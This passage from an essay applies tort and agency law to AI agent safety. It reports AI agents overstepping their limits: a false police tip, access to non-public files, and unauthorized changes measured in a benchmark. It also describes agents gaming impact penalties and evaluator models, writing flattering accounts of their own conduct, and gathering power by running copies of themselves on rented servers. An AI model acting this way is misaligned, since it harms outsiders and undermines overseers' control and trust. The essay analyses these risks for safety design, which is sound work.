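In both cases, asking whether the agent had permission is the earliest way to identify the wrong. The model could have known that the tip was improper before pressing "submit", without estimating how the police would react. The agent at the portal would have had to stop at the first non-public file, whatever the file held. Asking whether harm was foreseeable can also identify the wrong in advance, but only if the agent takes unlikely harms seriously. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police point out that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Yet an agent that expected a spam filter to catch its message could have estimated the expected harm as close to zero.

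Nuisance is the least useful test here. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". The Jacques could have objected to the intrusion on their field in the same way, even though it did little damage.

A crude permission test would have failed, though, because the police site accepts forms from anyone, and an agent that checked only whether it could submit one would have gone ahead. The scope of the invitation matters here, as it does with the banisters. Anthropic's staff had also asked the model to perform tasks on webpages, so in a sense it had its user's permission, but it did not have the police's.

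Both incidents are also favourable examples for a strict permission test, because nobody would defend what the agents did. Such a test would stop many harmless actions too, and two incidents are not enough to estimate how many.

### When the agent should ask

If permission is unclear, an AI agent can ask for it. English law did not always require this of human agents. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. Asking him a question would have taken months by sea. The agents shipped about 400 tons in one vessel and meant to send more in another. The House of Lords held that he had to accept the sugar, because his letter was ambiguous and the agents had followed one reasonable reading of it in good faith.

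The Court of Appeal took a stricter view in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), where Lord Justice Robert Goff said that someone who can see that an instruction is ambiguous should normally ask for clarification if modern communications make it easy. An AI agent can send a question in a second, though its user may take hours to answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, once dealt with side effects in a similar way. Under the 2025 version, a model working independently had to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which could include the side effects the user would accept, such as spending money. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026)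 explains that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

In legal terms, this approach relies more on implied permission than on an agreed list. It should help with the many small things that users forget to mention, but a model may infer permission for whatever it thinks the user would want. Faithfulness to the user's intent also does little to protect owners like the Philadelphia police, who have to rely mostly on the other values and on the boundaries that OpenAI sets.

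*Task Success Is Not Enough* also measures the drawbacks of having agents ask permission. On 115 of the riskier tasks, three models received an extra instruction to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the company or changing anything the user had not named.

| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes, before and after | Goals met, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, then 5.2% | 95.7%, then 79.1% |
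| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, then 12.2% | 93.9%, then 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, then 7.0% | 97.4%, then 84.3% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.4 left about 17 more tasks unfinished per 100 and made unauthorized changes in 13 fewer. The instruction is worthwhile if an unauthorized change is at least 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task, which is probably true of an email to the wrong customer but not of a comment on an internal ticket. The figure of 17 is also an overestimate, because nobody was there to answer the agent's questions during the test. In an office, many of those tasks would have been finished later.

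A milder instruction, to list every planned change before making any, lowered goal completion by at most 7 points, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A model can ignore either instruction, as the models often did when told to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who wants more certainty can build an approval step into the tool, for example by keeping an email to an outsider in the drafts folder until the user approves it.

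## How a court's judgment differs from a training signal

A court judges a single past event. It hears witnesses and two opposing sides, each with good reason to correct the other, and it explains its decision. A reinforcement-learning agent gets only a number as feedback. Two agents can earn the same score for different reasons, and the designer can't tell from the score alone which reason the training has strengthened.

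### Judging before the act

A court usually compares what happened with a single alternative, but an agent must choose before anything has happened. If it can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, and no judge could assess them all.

Tort law also requires people to look ahead. Rane describes foreseeability as an expectation that people mentally simulate the chain of cause and effect before they act, including how others will react. They don't do this exhaustively. A driver slows down near a school out of a habit that other people's accidents helped to form, without comparing every possible outcome. Training can form similar habits in an agent, so that most of the weighing is done before the agent has to act.

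An agent could also submit its few best plans to a judge. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where a language model called "Judge.AI" decides cases after the fact and can give advisory opinions beforehand. American federal courts refuse to give such opinions because the Constitution limits them to actual disputes, but this restriction doesn't apply to the designer of an agent.

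During training, the designer can copy a court more closely by letting the agent finish and then judging what it did. The danger is that the judge will punish bad luck instead of carelessness. Suppose a careless shortcut has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and the penalty for an accident is 500 points. An agent penalized only for actual accidents loses 5 points per shortcut on average, but 99 times out of 100 it loses nothing. The standard deviation of the penalty is about 50 points, so it would take roughly 2,500 shortcuts to estimate the average with a standard error of 1 point. If the judge deducts 5 points for the risk itself, as with the robot that left the gas on, the agent receives the same penalty for every shortcut.

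### The bad man

In his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would. Such a man doesn't care about ethical rules, but he does want to avoid paying damages or going to prison. The law therefore gives him as much reason to behave as it gives a good man, as long as it attaches sanctions to the right things.

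Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, expects companies that build robots to minimise their liability rather than the harm their robots cause. In one example, five teenagers chase a ball into the path of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for everyone the car injures, so it pays less if the car swerves. Some places deny compensation to victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident. There the company would owe the teenagers nothing but would still have to pay the passenger, so it would pay less if the car hit the teenagers. The company's preferred choice reverses only because the liability rule changes, since the two situations are morally the same.

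Casey proposes that voters change the law until a bad robot has as much reason as a good one to behave ethically. The equivalent for an impact penalty is to keep correcting the deviation measure. This may not be enough, because an agent can search for whatever the measure still misses.

Legal standards have gaps too, but most people don't look for them. Rane points out that nearly everyone has an idea of reasonable behaviour, can explain it, and can safely assume that others share some of it. A system trained only to score well may not share any of it. Suppose a test misses one in every 1,000 harmful plans. A person who thinks of three profitable but harmful plans has a 0.3% chance of finding one the test misses. An agent that searches through 10,000 such plans has a chance of more than 99.99%. The penalty then makes matters worse, because it rules out the harmful plans the test catches and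 leaves the agent with those it misses.

Holmes described the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart, who co-wrote *Causation in the Law*, asked why the law should not be at least as concerned with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what it requires if someone will tell him what that is. A designer should want a puzzled agent, one that treats the penalty as information about what to avoid. But a bad agent and a puzzled one earn the same score on every plan that is scored correctly in testing. They differ only on the plans that the test misses, and the designer doesn't know which plans those are.

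Another reply is to limit the search. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from the plans a person might plausibly make, ranks them by reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the average harm of the plans it started from. If people's plans do 0.02 points of harm on average and *q* is 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.2 points, however badly the reward is designed. By starting from people's plans, the agent also picks up their unwritten standards. But it gives up excellent plans that no person would have considered, and finding those may be the reason for building it.

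### Whether there is a rule to copy

Unlike a fixed formula, a judge can counter a clever scheme by deciding afterwards that it was unreasonable, even if no earlier case mentioned anything like it. The legal realists, a group of American scholars and judges most active in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that judges routinely did this. In their view, rules seldom settle a hard case, so judges decide it on grounds of policy or fairness and then write an opinion in the language of rules.

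In his dissent in *Palsgraf*, a proximate cause case about an exploding parcel, Judge Andrews wrote that the law stops tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. He called this "practical politics". Lord Denning was just as frank in *Lamb v Camden*, where squatters had damaged a house. He said that the limit was ultimately a question of policy for the judges, and one of his reasons for not holding the council liable was that householders usually insure against such damage.

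If this is right, a designer who looks for the rule behind proximate cause will find only judges exercising judgment in each case. The paraffin and cyanide cases, in which the result depended on how broadly the judges described the harm, suggest that it is at least partly right. The judges' policy reasons may not suit an agent either. Mrs Lamb's insurance is relevant to who should pay for the damage to her house, but it doesn't make flooding the house any less bad.

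Still, a vague standard need not be arbitrary. When participants in the experiments of *How to make a reasonable person* imagined how a harmful outcome could have been avoided, they changed actions that were both relevant and abnormal. They based their reasonable person on the defendant and kept the defendant's normal attributes. A designer could construct a baseline of careful conduct similarly, by replacing the one unusual thing the agent did and leaving the rest unchanged. Tobia et al. (2025) propose that "reasonable" has a common core of meaning across languages and legal systems, contrary to the traditional view that the word is usefully vague and has no essential meaning. They test this proposal in a cross-cultural study.

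People can also learn a practice that nobody can write down. The realist critique is a good reason not to expect a formula for proximate cause, but a system might still learn the practice from examples, and language models have been trained on many.

### Language models as judges of reasonableness

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether models judge carelessness as ordinary people do. It started from an experiment on human participants in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021). Participants read about accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution, and their answers gave a negligence score on a 21-point scale. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking.

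Arbel gave the same stories to seven models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In half the runs, the model played one of 99 invented characters with a given age, income and political outlook. Each story went to a fresh session, so that a model couldn't make its answers consistent with earlier ones. The runs produced 5,529 usable judgments. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence score.

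| Who judged | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 points | 1.1 points (not statistically significant) |
| Models without a character | 8.50 points | 6.75 points |
| Models playing a character | 9.71 points | 4.41 points |

People cared far more about what others do than about Hand's comparison of costs and risks. The models ranked the two in the same order, although legal textbooks teach the opposite, so their answers probably reflected more than memorized doctrine. But the effect of what others do was roughly twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost was four times as large when the models were assigned characters. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. This is a serious drawback for an impact penalty, because setting one requires an amount.

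Closer agreement with lay people would not always be an improvement. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed the forecasts of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Hand still held these owners liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure". A model that weights custom as heavily as these models did might excuse an agent for skipping a safety check because most other agents skip it.

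Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models directly for amounts. Their 25 questions included how many weeks late a building project may reasonably be. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. One question close to nuisance law asked how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood may hold. On that question, the models' answers were no higher or lower overall than people's, but they were much more alike. Half of the models' answers fell within 2 events of the middle answer, compared with 5 for people. The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 25 questions, and was usually narrower.

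The models also tended to favour governments and companies. Their median answer allowed the government to detain an immigrant for 90 days before removal, while people's median was 10 days. The models' answers put a reasonable amount for a carmaker to spend on extra safety features at 5% of its profits, while people's answers put it at 15%. Across all the questions, the models' answers were most like those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive and want more research, but a company that used such a model to judge its own agent might get lenient judgments without intending to.

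Agreement among similar judges creates a further problem when an agent trains against them. If ten independent judges each miss a harmful plan 10% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the judges are ten copies of one model, the chance is still 10%. Judges from different companies would fall in between.

Models compare well with judges at applying a settled rule. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had already given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger hurt in a car crash had suffered $750,000 of pain and similar losses. Nebraska law would award her the full amount, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. The task was to choose which state's law applied, using either a strict rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard (the law of the state most closely connected with the case).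 GPT-5 chose correctly in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time.

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges did seem reluctant to limit the victim's compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. In an earlier experiment, which Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, based on a war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, which had influenced 31 federal judges. "The AI was a formalist," Posner said of that result in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

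This would worry a realist. Posner and Saran raise the possibility that judges who depart from the letter of the law help it develop and keep the public's trust. If so, a perfect formalist could endanger the rule of law. For an agent's designer, formalism is an advantage when the question is whether a change was on the user's list. It is less useful for proximate cause, if proximate cause is a practice of making sensible exceptions. These experiments didn't test that, because none of them included a question about how far responsibility for an accident should extend.

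Models can also be persuaded. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had them play jurors with various profiles in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions tended to persist, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. The role may explain the difference from the war crimes and car crash cases, where the models played judges. Either way, an agent that writes the only account of its own conduct could learn to put the flattering part first. A designer can prevent some of this by showing the judge a record of the agent's actions instead of its explanation.

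In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that consulting a model makes judging more objective. Supporters of the practice hope to replace a judge's subjective choices with evidence of how people understand the law, but someone still has to choose the model, the wording of the question and the characters the model plays. In Arbel's experiment, the characters alone reduced the effect of cost by a third. A designer can check those choices against human answers, as Arbel did, but only for questions that people have already answered.

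### The values that impact penalties were meant to avoid

Impact penalties were appealing partly because they seemed to need no account of human values. A robot can leave a vase alone without knowing why anyone likes vases. Tort law does need such an account, because "reasonable", "substantial" and "ordinary use" are all value judgments. Borrowing from it looks circular because the designer wanted a penalty when values were too hard to specify, and now needs those values to specify the penalty.

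Pessimists about impact measures think the difficulty was there from the start. In the real world, a measure that ignores values would mostly register waste heat and moving air, so the designer has to choose a level of description that reflects what people care about. If the agent can learn that much about people, they ask why it shouldn't pursue what people want, without the penalty.

Critics also argue that a correct penalty can't make up for a sufficiently bad reward. If the reward overvalues some result by 1,000 points, an agent that weights the penalty at λ = 1 will do 900 points of correctly measured harm to get it. They add that competing developers have a reason to lower λ, because a cautious agent gets less done. Finally, they argue that many of the changes people fear from AI would be gradual and would come from agents doing what their users asked, so it is unclear what a low-impact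 version of those changes would be.

The best answer to the charge of circularity is that the law supplies values already worked out in public. Kolt and colleagues contrast legal rules, which in a democracy should come from transparent and accountable institutions, with the specifications that AI companies write for their own models with little outside input. A designer who takes a noise threshold from the courts at least doesn't have to defend it as a personal preference.

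A designer can penalize side effects knowing only some of people's values. Similarly, a judge can decide that a month without sleep is too much to ask of a neighbour without having a view on how she should spend her days. People agree more about serious harms than about what makes life good, so a designer is more likely to identify the harms correctly. An AI system may be able to learn some of these values without asking. Rohin Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that infers what people want from how they have already arranged a place. If a vase is still whole in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, which suggests they don't want it broken.

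Nuisance law is public but not fully settled. Judges disagreed about the Tate Modern case, and English and American courts treat the usefulness of an activity differently. The designer must also decide whose law to apply. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are. For harm to outsiders, the law of the place where the affected people are is the most sensible choice, because a neighbour should not lose her protection when a company moves its servers abroad.

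The law does little about the pessimists' other complaints. It can't correct an inflated reward. It can hold every developer to the same minimum λ, so that none gains by lowering it too far, but that requires legislation and enforcement and is separate from the design of the penalty.

### Power gained without a wrong

Some effects that impact measures were built to restrain are not torts. Suppose a user tells an agent to earn money by trading second-hand furniture. The agent trades honestly, saves the profits, rents a thousand servers and runs copies of itself on them. Everyone it deals with consents and receives a fair price. Nobody has suffered harm that the agent caused or could have foreseen, and it has not disturbed any neighbours or entered anything without permission.

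Attainable utility preservation would penalize the change. Suppose the agent could expect 10 points from each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 16, 15 and 19 points once it has the servers. The gains total 20, and dividing by the baseline total of 30 gives a penalty of 0.67λ. A measure that counts only losses to other people would give a penalty of zero.

The common law has long let people accumulate economic power, even aggressively. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow & Co* (1892), a group of shipowners cut their prices to drive a rival out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords rejected the rival's claim because the group had used no unlawful means and was pursuing its own trade. An agent with a penalty based on tort would, like the companies Casey describes, have no incentive to hold back where the law imposes no sanction. It would also have a reason to seek power, since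 money and computing capacity help with almost any task. If it later used them badly, it might cause a loss that no court could repair.

Other branches of law deal with this better. Trustees and agents must not profit from their position without permission, even if nobody loses by it. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hold it for the child, even though the child could not have obtained it. A similar rule for an AI agent would forbid it to keep money, accounts or passwords beyond what its task requires. But the person the rule protects can waive it, so a user who wants the agent to acquire a thousand servers could simply permit it.

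Competition law protects outsiders from some concentrations of power, and it can apply before anyone has done wrong. In the United States, companies must notify the government of large mergers in advance, and the Clayton Act forbids a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". An agent could similarly be required to report to someone other than its user, such as the company that runs it, before its resources pass a fixed threshold. The threshold would have to apply to the combined resources of the agent and all its copies, because otherwise a thousand copies could each rent one server without having to report it.
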